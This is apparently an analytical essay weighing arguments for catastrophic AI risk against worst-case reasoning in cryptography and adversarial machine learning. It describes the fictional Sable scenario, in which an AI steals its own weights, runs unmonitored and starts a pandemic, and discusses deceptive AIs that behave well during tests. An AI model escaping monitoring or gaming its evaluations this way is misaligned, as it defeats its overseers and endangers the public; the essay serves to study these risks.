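The trend in AI abilities is better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to take over AI research and speed it up. In December 2025, Kraus described Sable, the fictional AI in their book, as able to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Less than a year later, Alpöge and Claude proved it. Asia Times reported in July 2026 that an AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem in mathematics. These results make it much harder to argue that machines can only repeat what people already know. They are weaker evidence about skills such as running a conspiracy, because developers can check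 a proof far more easily than a plan for deceiving a government.

There is also no known reason why ability should stop at the human level. The supplement's *Isn't there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?* argues that brains consist of parts that people can study, and that machines needn't copy brains anyway. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess by finding moves in a very different way than he did. *Plenty of Room Above Us* attributes the human level to accidents of biology, such as slow neurons and the width of a primate's birth canal. It would be a coincidence if these accidents had also produced the greatest possible intelligence.

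The absence of a ceiling on AI capability doesn't establish how difficult each further advance will be. Despite its news about mathematics, the Asia Times article argues that AI faces diminishing returns like everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that aeroplanes and nuclear weapons once seemed unattainable, although physics allowed them, but physics also allows a crewed voyage to another star, which nobody has managed. Together, the three kinds of support make it reasonable to plan for superintelligence, but they don't show that it is bound to arrive.

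People who don't share the book's conclusion can accept this support. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that there is a serious chance of AI far smarter than humans within a decade, and that preparing for it means much more than aligning it. The dangers it lists include new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. Since people arrive at the premise for such different purposes, it is not just a restatement of "AI will kill everyone".

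Evidence for superhuman capability has to fit the definition of superintelligence being used. Kraus quotes two from the book: an AI that exceeds "every human at almost every mental task", and one that is "smarter than humanity collectively". The second is a much higher standard. A system could be a better biologist than any living person and still achieve less than all the world's biologists together. Running many copies might close that gap, but the copies would need computers, which an escaped AI would lack. Evidence that AI is overtaking individual experts supports the first definition more than the second.

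Accepting that the system will exist also doesn't establish that it would win. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lays out the argument as a chain of conditionals, in which the ability to take control from humans is a separate premise with its own support. Superhuman AI might destroy humanity quickly through better technology and strategy, or AI systems might gradually gain control because they acquire power and resources more readily than people do. The second route doesn't require any single system that could overpower everyone, so someone who finds the cavalry comparison unconvincing could still accept it.

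### Two theories that predict the same things

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, has a different answer to the charge of unfalsifiability. Replying to a critic who complained that MIRI was more than 99% sure of doom but made no unusual predictions about what would happen first, he argued that falsifiability is a relation between two theories. If a dog is in a burning room, someone who predicts that the fire will spread and kill the dog can soon refute a rival who expects the fire to go out. But if the rival agrees that the fire will spread and expects the dog to survive, nothing they see before the end will settle the matter, and each theory is equally untestable against the other.

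Bayes' theorem makes the symmetry plain. With T again standing for the theory that AI is heading for catastrophe, R for its rival and E for an observation, the theorem in terms of odds is

odds of T against R after E = odds before E × P(E given T) / P(E given R)

If the theories make the same predictions until the catastrophe, the last fraction is 1 until then, and it is still 1 if T and R are swapped. So Kokotajlo is right that a person can't treat safety as the default conclusion when nobody can test the danger.

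Popper's notion, however, applies to one theory at a time, so a theory can be unfalsifiable even when its rival is falsifiable. As another participant in the discussion pointed out, "the sky is green" rules something out, but "the sky could be green or not green" rules out nothing, whatever its rival. A theory that fits every outcome also fares badly by Kokotajlo's own standard when its rival makes a more specific prediction that comes true. Suppose T gives each of two possible outcomes a 50% chance, while R gives 90% to the one that then happens. After five independent observations like this, the odds have shifted towards R by a factor of about 19, although nothing has refuted T.

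The symmetry therefore holds only where both theories make the same prediction. Kokotajlo notes that many people once denied that general AI would arrive in their lifetimes, and that events have since counted against that view. This is a fair point in favour of those who predicted it, but it supports the capability premise, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil also predicted very capable AI without predicting doom. The successful prediction therefore can't help anyone choose between Kurzweil's optimism and MIRI's pessimism.

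The symmetry also doesn't justify great confidence in either theory. Someone who starts at 50% needs evidence 99 times as likely under T as under R to reach 99% confidence in T. If the two theories agree about everything observable, only theoretical argument can justify that increase. The critic complained that an understanding of intelligence good enough to justify 99% confidence in doom should also produce some other precise predictions. That seems reasonable, but the same applies to 99% confidence in safety. Claiming only a 10% chance of catastrophe requires much less justification.

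### Stories about how it might happen

Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on the story of Sable, an AI that steals its own weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs a copy that nobody is monitoring. Sable gets access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, and later improves itself into a superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues object to how much of the book is fiction, but Yudkowsky and Soares say in the supplement's *Resources for Part II* that the scenario "isn't a prediction". They write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that the arguments in the first part of the book "are what ultimately carry the case".

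Detailed stories are nearly always improbable. If a plot has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole plot has about an 11% chance. The supplement sketches other openings, including one where AI progress stalls for years before a breakthrough and one where AI spreads gradually through the economy without a breakthrough. It argues that nearly all of these paths lead to the same outcome, which is therefore easier to predict than the path to it.

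This can be true, depending on how the paths are related. A hundred independent paths with a 2% chance each would give about an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. But if every path requires the AI to copy itself out of the company unnoticed, and there is a 30% chance that it can, then the chance that at least one succeeds can't exceed 30%, no matter how many paths there are.

Some of Kraus's objections to the story apply only to the pandemic, while others apply to many possible plots. Better security at biological laboratories would obstruct the pandemic, but Sable could try something else. Kraus also points out that the company does no real safety testing, no meaningful regulations exist, intelligence agencies blame human hackers for Sable's cyberattacks, and nobody suspects an AI of causing the plague. A more alert world would make many plots harder, so replacing the pandemic with another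 weapon would not answer this criticism.

AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how the makers of a video version changed several abilities of Sable, the scenario's AI, to bring them closer to those of current systems. The story's outline evidently doesn't depend on every ability that Yudkowsky and Soares gave Sable, since the video tells it with a less exotic AI.

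Critics have a stronger complaint when a defender abandons each path as soon as someone challenges it but keeps the general claim at full strength. If someone says that a house is easy to burgle, one locked window means little, but the claim becomes less believable if every door and window they suggest turns out to be locked. A defender can reply that a superintelligence would think of routes that people can't, just as Stockfish finds moves that a spectator would miss. That is a reason not to treat the failure of human plans as decisive, but it also means that a plausible human plan can't add much support, since a defender who counts plausible plans as evidence must also count the ones that failed.

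The supplement isn't entirely consistent about how literally readers should take the story. Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones, but they call its ending their "actual best guess according to what's physically possible". In that ending, the AI covers the earth with power plants and sends probes into space. Even if the route to it is only an illustration, the ending is a claim about capability that people can dispute on its merits.

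They also invite unpersuaded readers to write an equally detailed story. In their experience, the AI in optimistic stories tends to be either unrealistically easy to align or "unrealistically powerless", contrary to the arguments in Chapter 6. The exercise is useful because it makes an optimist say who would stop the AI and how. But a reader who doubts Chapter 6 has no reason to find a weaker AI unrealistic, so dismissing that reader's story for contradicting that chapter would beg the question.

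## Worst-case assumptions in cryptography and computer security

Designers of ciphers and secure computer systems routinely plan for an attacker stronger than any they have met. Defenders of the argument for catastrophic AI risk sometimes cite this practice as a precedent for assuming a superintelligence. But security engineers limit the attacker in a threat model, which sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. They then assume the worst outcome possible within those limits.

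### What the attacker knows and controls

In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures a full description of it. Only the key, a piece of secret information that users can easily change, should need to stay hidden. An army can replace a stolen key in minutes, but it takes years to replace a cipher machine that thousands of operators have learnt to use.

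Kerckhoffs's principle is that a cipher should be secure even if the attacker knows everything about its design except the key. No cipher would be secure against an attacker who also had the key, because that attacker could decrypt messages just as the intended reader does. Keeping even a short key secret can be enough for security. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

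Publishing a design also lets outsiders look for flaws in it. Moni Naor's *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003) credits Kerckhoffs with the idea that public scrutiny makes ciphers more secure, but adds that cryptographers have seriously followed it only since the 1970s.

A century after Kerckhoffs, the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls the whole network. This attacker can read, block, alter and redirect every message, and can send new ones under any name, but cannot break the encryption. If a customer sends a bank an encrypted order to pay someone £100, the attacker can still record the order and resend it the next day without decrypting it. The bank will then pay twice unless each order carries a number that the bank accepts only once.

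Few real attackers control every message, and some can break weak encryption, so the Dolev–Yao model is too pessimistic in one respect and too optimistic in another. It is useful because it separates flaws in a system's design from weaknesses in its encryption. If a system fails in this model, better encryption won't fix it. If the model also let the attacker break encryption, every system that relied on encryption would fail, and nobody could use the model to tell a good design from a bad one.

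### Unlimited and feasible computation

Some ciphers withstand an attacker with unlimited computing power. The best known is the one-time pad, in which the sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message and use it only once. With the letters numbered from A = 0 to Z = 25, the sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, subtracting 26 whenever the total passes 25. The key QTDZBR turns the message ATTACK into QMWZDB, but the key ZIDRMX turns the message RETIRE into the same ciphertext.

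For every other six-letter message, too, exactly one of the 308,915,776 possible keys produces QMWZDB. Since all the keys are equally likely, an eavesdropper learns only the message's length. The encrypted text is equally probable whatever the six-letter message was, so by Bayes' theorem the eavesdropper's probabilities stay at their priors. A faster computer would only let the eavesdropper list the possible messages sooner.

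The one-time pad is still secure only if the attacker can't get the key. An attacker who photographs it, or talks a courier into handing it over, can read everything. The two sides also have to secretly exchange a key as long as all the messages they will ever send combined, which is impractical for most purposes. Naor writes that almost every interesting task in cryptography, apart from a few notable exceptions such as the one-time pad, requires assuming that some calculation takes more computing power than the attacker has. Nobody has been able to prove these assumptions.

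The main example is public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate without first sharing a secret. The receiver publishes one key for encrypting and keeps another for decrypting. In the RSA system, the public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers p and q. Anyone who finds p and q can calculate the private key (Zhang 2026, *What AI Cannot Solve*). An attacker with unlimited computing power could find them by trying every possible factor, so RSA can be secure only against attackers who can't do that much computation.

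Naor states such assumptions precisely, using the size of the problem n, the attacker's available time t, and a chance of success ε. Let N be the product of two randomly chosen n-bit primes. The assumption that factoring is hard is that no algorithm A running within time t satisfies

P(A finds p and q, given N) > ε

The phrase "no algorithm" includes algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. The assumption limits how much attackers can compute but not how clever they are, and Zhang points out that standard definitions of security already cover attackers who use AI. But people believe that factoring is hard largely because mathematicians have looked for a fast method and failed. That failure becomes weaker evidence once AI systems that are better at mathematics join the search.

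### How a proof by reduction works

Cryptographers usually prove a scheme secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also solve a problem they believe is hard. In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, for example, everyone knows N, but only the receiver knows the two large primes, p and q, whose product is N, as in RSA. To encrypt a number x, the sender squares it, divides by N and sends the remainder. Breaking the scheme means finding a number whose square leaves the same remainder.

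Suppose somebody has a machine that can do this. A person who wants to factor N can use the machine as follows:

1. Pick a random number x, and let y be the remainder when x² is divided by N.
2. Give y to the machine, which returns a number z whose square also leaves the remainder y.
3. Since x² − z² = (x − z)(x + z) is now a multiple of N, each of the primes p and q must divide one of the two brackets.
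4. Calculate the greatest common divisor of x − z and N, which is quick. If p and q divide different brackets, it is one of the two primes.

For example, if N = 77 and x = 10, then x² is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Suppose the machine returns z = 32, whose square, 1,024, also leaves a remainder of 23. Then x and z differ by 22, and the greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, so 77 = 7 × 11.

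Nearly every y has four square roots, and the machine can't determine which one the person started from. Two of the four give the factors, so each attempt succeeds half the time, and the chance that ten attempts all fail is about one in a thousand. A machine that broke Rabin's scheme could therefore be used to factor N, so if factoring N is infeasible, breaking the scheme is too.

A fast way to factor would break RSA, but the lack of one would not prove RSA secure, because there might also be a way to read RSA messages without factoring. Naor therefore treats the difficulty of RSA as a separate assumption from the difficulty of factoring.

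The proof for Rabin's scheme also assumes that the attacker sees only the public key and the encrypted messages. If the owner of the private key decrypts numbers the attacker chooses, those answers can replace the machine's in the proof, and the attacker can factor N. The same algebra therefore shows that the scheme is secure under one threat model and insecure under another. For this reason, modern definitions specify both the attacker's access and what counts as a break, and they are often very strict. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, forging a valid signature on anything the owner never signed counts as a break, even if the message is gibberish.

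In Naor's summary, a proof of this kind shows that either the scheme is secure or the assumption is false. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015) conclude in *Cryptographic Assumptions* that such proofs are "ultimately only as good as the assumptions they are based on".

### Which assumptions people can test

Naor begins with a story about two cryptographers. Alice has invented a signature scheme and can prove it secure, given an assumption about the new functions it uses. Bob wonders whether this assumption is any weaker than "this signature scheme is secure". If it isn't, the proof assumes its own conclusion. Goldwasser and Kalai propose as a governing principle that cryptographers rely on assumptions independent of the schemes they are meant to support. Davis made a similar complaint about superintelligence when he accused Bostrom of building near-omnipotence into the idea of great intelligence.

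Naor's remedy is to ask how somebody would show that an assumption was false. Ideally, its supporters publish a challenge that a person could solve only if the assumption had failed, and whose solution anyone can check. Naor grades assumptions mainly by the cost of checking:

| Grade | Checking a claimed refutation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiently falsifiable | Cost depends on the logarithm of 1/ε | Factoring is hard |
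| Falsifiable | Cost may depend on 1/ε itself | The RSA problem is hard |
| Somewhat falsifiable | The checker may have to run the attacker's program | A particular signature scheme is secure |
| None of these | No known way to check | "Knowledge of exponent" |

The first two grades differ greatly when ε is small. If ε is one in a trillion, 1/ε is a trillion, but log₂(1/ε) is about 40.

The last example is, roughly, the assumption that a program can produce a certain pair of numbers only by starting from a secret exponent. More exactly, for every program that outputs such a pair, there is a second program that outputs both the pair and the exponent. To refute this, a critic would have to find a program with no such partner. But failing to find a partner, like failing to find a white raven, doesn't show that none exists.

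Naor goes beyond Popper's criterion by also asking how much effort a refutation would take and who could check it, which is close to asking whether an assumption is testable in practice.

Factoring challenges show how this works. RSA-896 is a published number of 270 digits. In September 2026, according to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), Stephen Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software to graphics processors (GPUs) and found the factors in ten days, using about 30 years of single-GPU computing. Anyone can check the answer with one multiplication. The result helps measure how fast the work grows with key size, but it doesn't refute the assumption for the 2,048-bit keys in common use. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) puts a 2,048-bit key about a hundred billion times beyond the reach of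 ordinary computers.

Naor admits that the grades don't account for the history of failed attacks, a major reason for trusting an assumption. A public challenge at least lets people build up that history.

Cryptographers don't always manage to base a scheme on an assumption they can test. One example is the succinct non-interactive argument (SNARG), a short proof sent in a single message. Someone could use a SNARG to convince a railway that an enormous timetabling problem has a solution, in a message far shorter than the timetable. Nobody should be able to produce a convincing proof of a false statement.

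In *Separating Succinct Non-Interactive Arguments From All Falsifiable Assumptions*, Gentry and Wichs (2010) showed that no "black-box" reduction can prove a SNARG secure using any falsifiable assumption. A black-box reduction supplies the attacker with inputs and reads its outputs but never looks at how it works. Gentry and Wichs call an assumption falsifiable if it can be stated as a game in which an efficient referee can tell whether the attacker has won. Nearly all the assumptions that cryptographers commonly use are falsifiable in this sense.

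The theorem rules out one way of proving SNARGs secure, but it doesn't show that they are insecure. Researchers went on to build SNARGs from unfalsifiable assumptions. Gentry and Wichs had assumed that the reduction doesn't run long enough to work out whether the disputed statement is true. In *Adaptively-Sound Succinct Arguments for NP from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Waters and Wu later got around the barrier by letting their reduction run that long. They had to assume that some of the underlying problems are much harder than cryptographers usually require, but every assumption was falsifiable. Their SNARG was the first of its kind to be secure even when a cheat picks the false statement after seeing the system's public settings. *On the Impossibility of SNARGs with Short CRS* (Chen and Jin, 2026) extends the original barrier to some SNARGs with a weaker guarantee, where the cheat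 must pick the statement before seeing those settings.

Cryptographers tolerate unfalsifiable assumptions, but they label them as such and work for years to replace them. An untestable premise about superintelligence could be treated the same way. It would not disqualify an argument, but a version that didn't need it would be better.

### Limits that AI moved in 2026

Assumptions about what attackers can feasibly compute may prove wrong, and AI has recently changed several of them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers and a Claude model had significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate digital signature scheme, and found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

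The two results differed in how easily other people could check them. As the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack took a few hours to run against a weaker version of the scheme, so the researchers could share the program and let anyone watch it recover keys. The AES result was a theoretical speed-up. A computer-checked proof can help verify such a claim, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

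In *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, Kovacs (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, reduced the cost of forging signatures for 1,024-bit RSA keys and found a cheaper way to factor the keys. Some systems still use this old key size, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Even without these improvements, about $30 million worth of computing would be enough to break a 1,024-bit key, according to an estimate in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation*.

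AI has helped attackers mainly by doing mathematics and improving software. In *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind trained a model to produce a number's factors directly. It succeeded on one of 15,523 numbers that were 68 bits long. An ordinary laptop running a standard program can factor a number of that size almost instantly.

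The last and most serious findings came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". They pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods that the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods. Both now plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

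The US government issued two notices about the discoveries on 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency called them "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports. In the other, three federal bodies, including the same agency, found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be right, because a spy can store encrypted messages today and read them years later, when some of the secrets will still matter.

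If a problem cryptographers assumed to be hard turns out to be easy, every proof that relied on it remains valid but no longer guarantees anything. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, observed that a party who breaks one cryptographic system can reduce trust in any other. If the affected algorithms are kept secret, a bank that doesn't know which assumption has failed has to question all the older ones it uses, which is a good reason to change to the new standards early.

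The new standards also depend on assumptions. ML-KEM, one of these standards, relies on a problem about noisy linear equations being hard to solve. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, unrelated to the weaknesses in the joint statement. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports that one paper describes a new quantum attack that would need far more operations than there are atoms in the universe. According to the article, the other three support the security of such systems.

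Zhang asks whether ciphers could instead use problems that no computer can solve, however intelligent its software. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and this holds for a superintelligence too. But Zhang concedes that this doesn't make any particular cipher secure. A cipher needs particular problems that are quick to create and hard to solve, while the theorem rules out only a method that works in every case, and many particular programs are easy to judge.

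### A guarantee without a forecast

The proof for Rabin's scheme shows that if an attacker can't factor N, the attacker can't read the messages. This is true whether or not anyone is trying to read them. Designers of encryption seldom have to estimate how likely a powerful attacker is, because a longer key costs very little, but they do when protection is expensive. Spending $30 million to break one key might make sense for an intelligence agency that wants a rival's military plans, but not for a thief who wants the password to a shopping account. Estimating that risk requires facts about budgets and motives, which the proof doesn't include.

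Cryptography's worst-case assumptions can support reasoning about what would follow if a superintelligence existed, but the claim that such a system is likely needs separate evidence. There may be other reasons for worst-case thinking about AI. The lack of a proof also doesn't show that a safeguard would fail. Naor could find no assumption behind AES simpler than "this scheme is secure", yet governments and banks have relied on it for more than twenty years because it has survived many attempts to break it. An attacker with unlimited computing power could defeat AES by trying every key, but that isn't evidence that anyone has such power.

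## Adversarial robustness, and which worst-case assumptions carry over to AI risk

Researchers in machine learning also plan for attackers, though with much less success than cryptographers. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model err. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a talk by the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini, an image classifier labels a photograph as a tabby cat with 88% confidence. After a change to the pixels that people can hardly see, it labels the photograph as guacamole with 99% confidence. The example shows that a model that does well on ordinary pictures can fail badly on pictures that look the same, though Carlini admits that nobody has a reason to make a classifier mistake a cat for guacamole.

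### The largest loss within a limit

Developers usually train a classifier to make its average error small. To make it robust, they can train it against the worst error an attacker could cause on each image. In the standard formulation, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the developer looks for

min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

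Here x is an image, y is its correct label, and θ stands for the numbers in the model that training adjusts. The loss L measures how wrong the model's answer is. For each image, the attacker adds the change δ, of size at most ε, that makes the loss largest. E is the average of this largest loss over the images the model is likely to meet, and the developer picks θ to make that average as small as possible. A common limit lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

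The worst change to an input can do far more damage than a typical one, even in a very simple model. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, has 3,072 colour values. Suppose a model adds up these values, counting some as positive and others as negative, and each value can go up or down by one. Random changes mostly cancel out, so the total typically shifts by about 55, the square root of 3,072. An attacker who chooses the direction of every change can shift it by 3,072.

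Random testing is therefore a poor way to find the worst case. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs one time in a billion (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*).

Mądry and colleagues also limited the attacker to methods that use information about how small changes in the image affect the loss. They compared this restriction to the limits cryptography assumes on an attacker's computing power. Their best CIFAR-10 model labelled 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack they tried.

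### Making a claim of robustness checkable

Carlini and colleagues tell anyone who proposes a defence to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. Without such a threat model, they write, proposals are "often either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable". The claim "this classifier is robust" is unfalsifiable if its author decides afterwards which attacks count, and trivially falsifiable if every attack counts, because anybody who can overwrite the numbers inside the model can refute it. A better claim would be that the classifier correctly labels at least 70% of a given set of images, whatever anyone does to them within 8 steps. A critic could refute that with a list of altered images, which other people could check.

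Critics have to follow the rules too. If researchers claim only that a defence works against changes up to a certain size, a critic who breaks it with a larger change has learnt something useful but hasn't refuted their claim. People arguing about superintelligence rarely agree on such rules beforehand.

Carlini and colleagues also require tests against an adaptive attacker, one who knows how the defence works and designs an attack for it. Surviving older attacks proves little, because their inventors tuned them to older defences. The tester should imagine an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time it takes but must still keep every change within ε.

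*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that the usual limit on attackers, which allows only changes too small to notice, had little to do with real attacks. People who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen to get past an automatic copyright check, and their viewers tolerate the obvious changes. Spammers write their messages from scratch instead of slightly altering existing ones. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would need unnoticeable changes and found no compelling example. In one popular scenario, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, but the attacker could simply knock the sign over.

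Carlini and colleagues accept that limiting attackers to tiny changes is unrealistic. They argue that a model that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker, so the easier problem is worth solving first. However, a model that withstands tiny changes may still fail against larger ones. Similarly, we shouldn't expect a safeguard to contain a superintelligence if it can't contain today's AI systems, but even a safeguard that contains today's systems may not contain a superintelligence.

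### How the claims have held up

Most defences for image classifiers have failed even under the easier conditions. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that researchers got round seven of nine defences from a leading conference in 2018, and then all thirteen from a later group. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Their best AI agent broke 21% of the real-world defences without human help. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, several agents together broke 37%.

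Many authors had tested their own defences badly. Carlini's talk describes a defence from a top security conference whose accuracy, in its authors' test, rose from 92% to nearly 100% under attack. An attack should not make a model more accurate, so the rise was a sign that something was wrong with the test. Carlini changed one character of the code, and accuracy under attack fell to 5%. Even careful authors are at a disadvantage because, as *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) observes, an attacker needs only one route that the defender has left open.

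The best surviving method is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on altered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected results for 186 robust models and compared them with ordinary models of the same or similar design:

| Images | Limit on the change | Mean accuracy, unaltered images | Mean accuracy under attack | Mean cost in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
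| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | 8/255 per value | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 in total | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | 8/255 per value | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 per value | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The first two rows use the same pictures, but the attack in the second is weaker, so a robustness figure means little without its threat model. The most robust model in the first row scores 75% under attack, up from 46% in 2017. Carlini says progress on this problem levelled off after 2020, despite some nine thousand papers.

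This record is good evidence that engineers overrate their own defences, which should worry anyone who plans to rely on an untried safeguard for a superintelligence. It is much weaker evidence of catastrophe, because a classifier that fails the worst-case test can still be safe to use if nobody attacks it or if something else catches its mistakes. For example, a self-driving car already has to cope with stop signs that the wind has knocked over, so it may also cope when an attack makes its classifier miss a sign.

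The image problem also has a natural limit, because a picture of a cat altered until it shows a dog is no longer a picture of a cat. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that newer problems, in which attackers have no such limit, are harder to define, solve and evaluate. The idea of a superintelligence doesn't set a limit either. Anyone assessing whether a safeguard would hold therefore has to specify how much computing power the AI has, how many copies of itself it can run, and how long it has to prepare.

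### When the worst case is evidence

Developers calculate adversarial robustness by taking the worst change to each image and averaging the results over images, because the attacker chooses the change but not the image. A similar distinction applies to AI risk. Assuming the worst is a good way to predict an outcome when something capable is choosing it and wants it to be bad, but not when nothing is choosing it, as with the weather.

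In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris (2021) listed several reasons for assuming the worst, which he thought AI safety researchers often confused with one another. Mary Phuong, commenting on the essay, proposed separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to focus on cases where they do. Only reasons for believing that things will go badly can support a high probability of catastrophe. For example, training for a night-time fire in a full hotel with a blocked staircase gives a fire brigade no evidence about how often hotels burn.

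The clearest reason to believe a worst-case assumption is the presence of an opponent. Suppose an AI proposes plans to ten clever people, and one plan in a million would do terrible damage without their noticing. An AI that picked plans at random would almost never propose one of these, but a misaligned AI that searched ten million plans for one would almost certainly succeed. Shlegeris therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that we should not be reassured if only a tiny share of an AI's possible actions would be disastrous.

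Shlegeris also says that a sceptic would have to show either that nothing is selecting for bad actions, that no bad actions exist, or that an adversary couldn't find them. The third depends on how capable the adversary is. Assuming that a misaligned AI will find any flaw that exists removes any limit on that capability, and a sceptic can reasonably ask for evidence that the AI would be that capable.

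Things can also go badly without an opponent if most possible outcomes are bad. Shlegeris cites *Risks from Learned Optimization*, in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training can lead to a deceptive AI by more paths than to a robustly aligned one. If they are right, training will probably produce a deceptive AI even though nothing in the process aims for one. The risk then depends on what proportion of the AIs that training might produce are aligned. If half were, Shlegeris writes, humanity would have a 50% chance of surviving.

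People may also make a worst-case assumption when deciding where to spend effort, because they want a solution that works in every case. The inventors of public-key encryption assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a method that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. AI safety researchers develop some methods assuming they will have no tools for seeing inside a model. They don't believe this, but they want methods that would still work if the tools failed.

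Someone may also want to work where effort makes the most difference. Shlegeris supposes that humanity's chance of success follows a logistic curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(progress − difficulty)))

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. A little extra progress therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much in an evenly balanced case as in a nearly hopeless or nearly safe one. Other things being equal, a researcher who puts the risk at 10% should work on cases worse than they expect, and one who puts it at 90% on cases better than they expect. Someone who reads only the first researcher's papers might easily mistake their grim scenarios for forecasts.

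Small dangers can also add up. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the team labelling an AI's training data and corrupts it. He thinks this is unlikely, but guesses that a hundred other scenarios are as plausible and that people should try to prevent each of them. This is mainly a reason for taking precautions, but it can also affect the forecast. If a hundred independent dangers each have a 0.1% chance of happening, there is about a 10% chance that at least one will. If each has a 1% chance, the total is about 63%. An argument for a high total therefore needs evidence about the individual chances, but it doesn't have to assume a superintelligence, since humans can also cause these dangers, as in the terrorist example.

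### Whether training is an opponent

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, objects to treating alignment as a branch of computer security. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that machine learning is much more forgiving than security. Swapping two neighbouring layers of a large model usually does little harm, while swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol tends to ruin it.

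His better argument is that training has no opponent. A security system that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block hardly any, because attackers learn what gets through. A training method that gives an AI humane values 99% of the time doesn't get worse in this way, because nothing in the training process searches for the cases where it fails.

Shlegeris had made the same point about stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the procedure that gradually adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its loss. "SGD isn't trying to kill you," he wrote, and he admitted that he had been getting this wrong until the day before. If a few of the models that training could produce would pass every test and then kill people, the risk depends on how common those models are, not on whether they exist.

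Both writers accept that a misaligned AI, once it exists, would be an opponent. A calculation can keep the two situations apart. Let m be the share of misaligned AIs among those that training might produce, and let c be the fraction of these that the developers' tests catch. If every aligned AI passes the tests, the share of misaligned AIs among those that pass is

m(1 − c) / (m(1 − c) + 1 − m)

Suppose a share m of AIs are misaligned before testing, and the tests catch a share c of those while passing every aligned AI. If m is 1%, then even if the tests catch nothing, only 1% of the AIs that pass are misaligned. If m is 90%, the misaligned share of those that pass is 82% when the tests catch half of the misaligned AIs, and 8% when they catch 99%. The worst-case assumption makes sense for c, because an AI that recognised a test could behave well until it was over, but not for m, which depends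 on how training works and what the developers reward.

A success rate of 99% may also be less reassuring than Pope suggests. If developers used his method to train a hundred AIs, and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one misaligned AI would again be 63%. Whether one would be enough to cause a catastrophe depends on what it could do and on what the other ninety-nine could do to stop it.

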